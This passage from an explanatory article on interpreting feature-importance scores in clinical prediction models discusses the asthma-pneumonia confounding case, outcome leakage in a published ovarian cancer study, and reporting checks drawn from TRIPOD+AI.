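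The pattern was real. Doctors knew pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than other patients. The team decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same rule, and perhaps similar ones that nobody had noticed.

Suppose that 15% of patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but 6% die with the intensive care they receive, and 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the records would give asthma an odds ratio of 0.52. If everyone received ordinary care, the odds ratio would be 1.43. The 0.52 is correct for predicting deaths as long as doctors keep treating asthma as an emergency, but it is dangerous if a hospital uses it to decide who can go home.

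Permutation importance would not have revealed this problem. It would have given asthma a positive score without showing whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk, and a high rank for asthma in a model of pneumonia deaths would not have seemed strange to a doctor. Caruana and colleagues advocated models that display a separate curve or term for each predictor, so that doctors can see an implausible effect and remove it. Removing the asthma term does not fully solve the problem if the model also includes inhaler prescriptions, which could produce the same effect.

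### What a ranking is useful for

Importance scores are still useful for several practical tasks that only require knowing how much a particular model relies on each predictor. One is finding leakage, which happens when a predictor contains information that would not be available at the time of prediction, often because it records the outcome itself. A suspiciously high score is a good reason to check a predictor for leakage.

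*A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction* (Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi, 2026) used data from PLCO, a large American cancer screening trial that enrolled people from 1993 to 2001. Of 78,209 women, 518 developed ovarian cancer. The researchers noticed that some variables predicted the cancer unusually well and removed eight of them, including age at death and whether the woman had died. They then kept all 518 women with cancer, added 518 randomly chosen women without it, and held out 208 of the combined group for testing. The best model classified 76% of the test women correctly and had an AUC of 0.84.

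The permutation importance of the remaining predictors suggests that the researchers missed a leak. Shuffling a variable called ph_ovar_sqx lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, or about 25 fewer of the 208 women classified correctly. Shuffling the next variable lowered it by 2.3 points, or about 5 women. The researchers describe the top variable as patient-reported history from before the diagnosis and conclude that questionnaires are valuable for early detection.

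The trial's documents suggest a different explanation. The National Cancer Institute's *Ovary Person (ovar_prsn) Data Dictionary* (2024) defines the variable as a personal history of ovarian, fallopian tube or peritoneal cancer before the woman entered the analysis of the supplemental questionnaire. According to the National Cancer Institute's *PLCO User Guide*, participants filled in that questionnaire in 2006 and 2007. The outcome is any such cancer diagnosed during the trial, until 2009. A woman diagnosed in 2003 who answered in 2006 would therefore have "yes" for both the predictor and the outcome. Unless a woman had the cancer before enrolling, a "yes" on this variable means that it was diagnosed during the trial, before she answered the questionnaire.

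Other high-ranking predictors may also leak information about the outcome. The second and third were the woman's age when she completed the same questionnaire and the number of days since she had enrolled. Women who died before 2006 could not complete it, and the researchers filled in missing numbers with the median, so these values may partly reveal who survived. The trial also supplies flags marking women to exclude from analysis because they already had cancer when they answered a questionnaire. The study used one of these flags as a predictor.

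SHAP and the built-in importance scores also ranked ph_ovar_sqx first, and the researchers took this agreement as evidence that the model reflects real risk indicators. All three measures correctly showed that the model relied on this variable far more than on any other, and a reader could find out why by looking up its definition. The dataset records the day of each diagnosis and questionnaire, so comparing the two would show which came first.

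Importance scores can also help a hospital drop expensive tests. The instability that Markus and colleagues found is useful here, because if many sets of predictors work about equally well, the hospital can choose a cheap one. Low scores suggest which tests to try leaving out, and refitting the model without any of them shows whether it still predicts well. Leaking variables need to be removed first, however. In the ovarian study, reducing the predictors to 20 lowered the accuracy of one boosted-tree model only from 76.4% to 74.5%, or four more errors among 208 women. But the 20 still included the leaking variable, so the small loss is weak evidence about which tests a clinic could do without.

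Finally, researchers can use a ranking to generate hypotheses. A laboratory cannot run experiments on 2,922 proteins, but it can reasonably use the UK Biobank scores to choose a few. A false lead at this stage wastes some time and money but harms no patients. The experiments must then provide the evidence for a causal effect. Researchers must also confirm the association in new patients, because they cannot fairly test a hypothesis on the same data they used to generate it.

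### What to look for in a paper

TRIPOD+AI, a guideline that Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, lists 27 items to report in studies of clinical prediction models, whether the models use regression or machine learning. Researchers should define the outcome and every predictor, including how and when they measured each one. They should describe how they handled missing data, how they built and tuned the model, and how many patients and outcome events they had. They should also report performance with confidence intervals and give enough detail about the model for others to use and test it.

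Complete reporting does not prevent mistakes. The ovarian study stated in a table that its leaking variable was not a leak, but the table also gave the variable's official definition, so readers could check the claim.

To judge a ranking, a reader also needs some information about the importance scores themselves:

- the exact measure, the performance score behind it, and whether the patients were held out from training;
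- which predictors are strongly correlated, and what happens when the analyst shuffles or drops them together;
- how much the ranks change when the analyst refits the model on resampled patients, and preferably on another hospital's data;
- the direction and shape of each important effect, since a plausible name can hide an implausible sign, as with asthma;
- any treatment that doctors gave because of a predictor and that could have changed the outcome.

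If a paper calls a predictor a risk factor, it should also report the predictor's unadjusted association with the outcome and say which patients were eligible for the database. If it recommends changing the predictor, readers should look for a trial or a separate analysis of that one exposure with stated causal assumptions.
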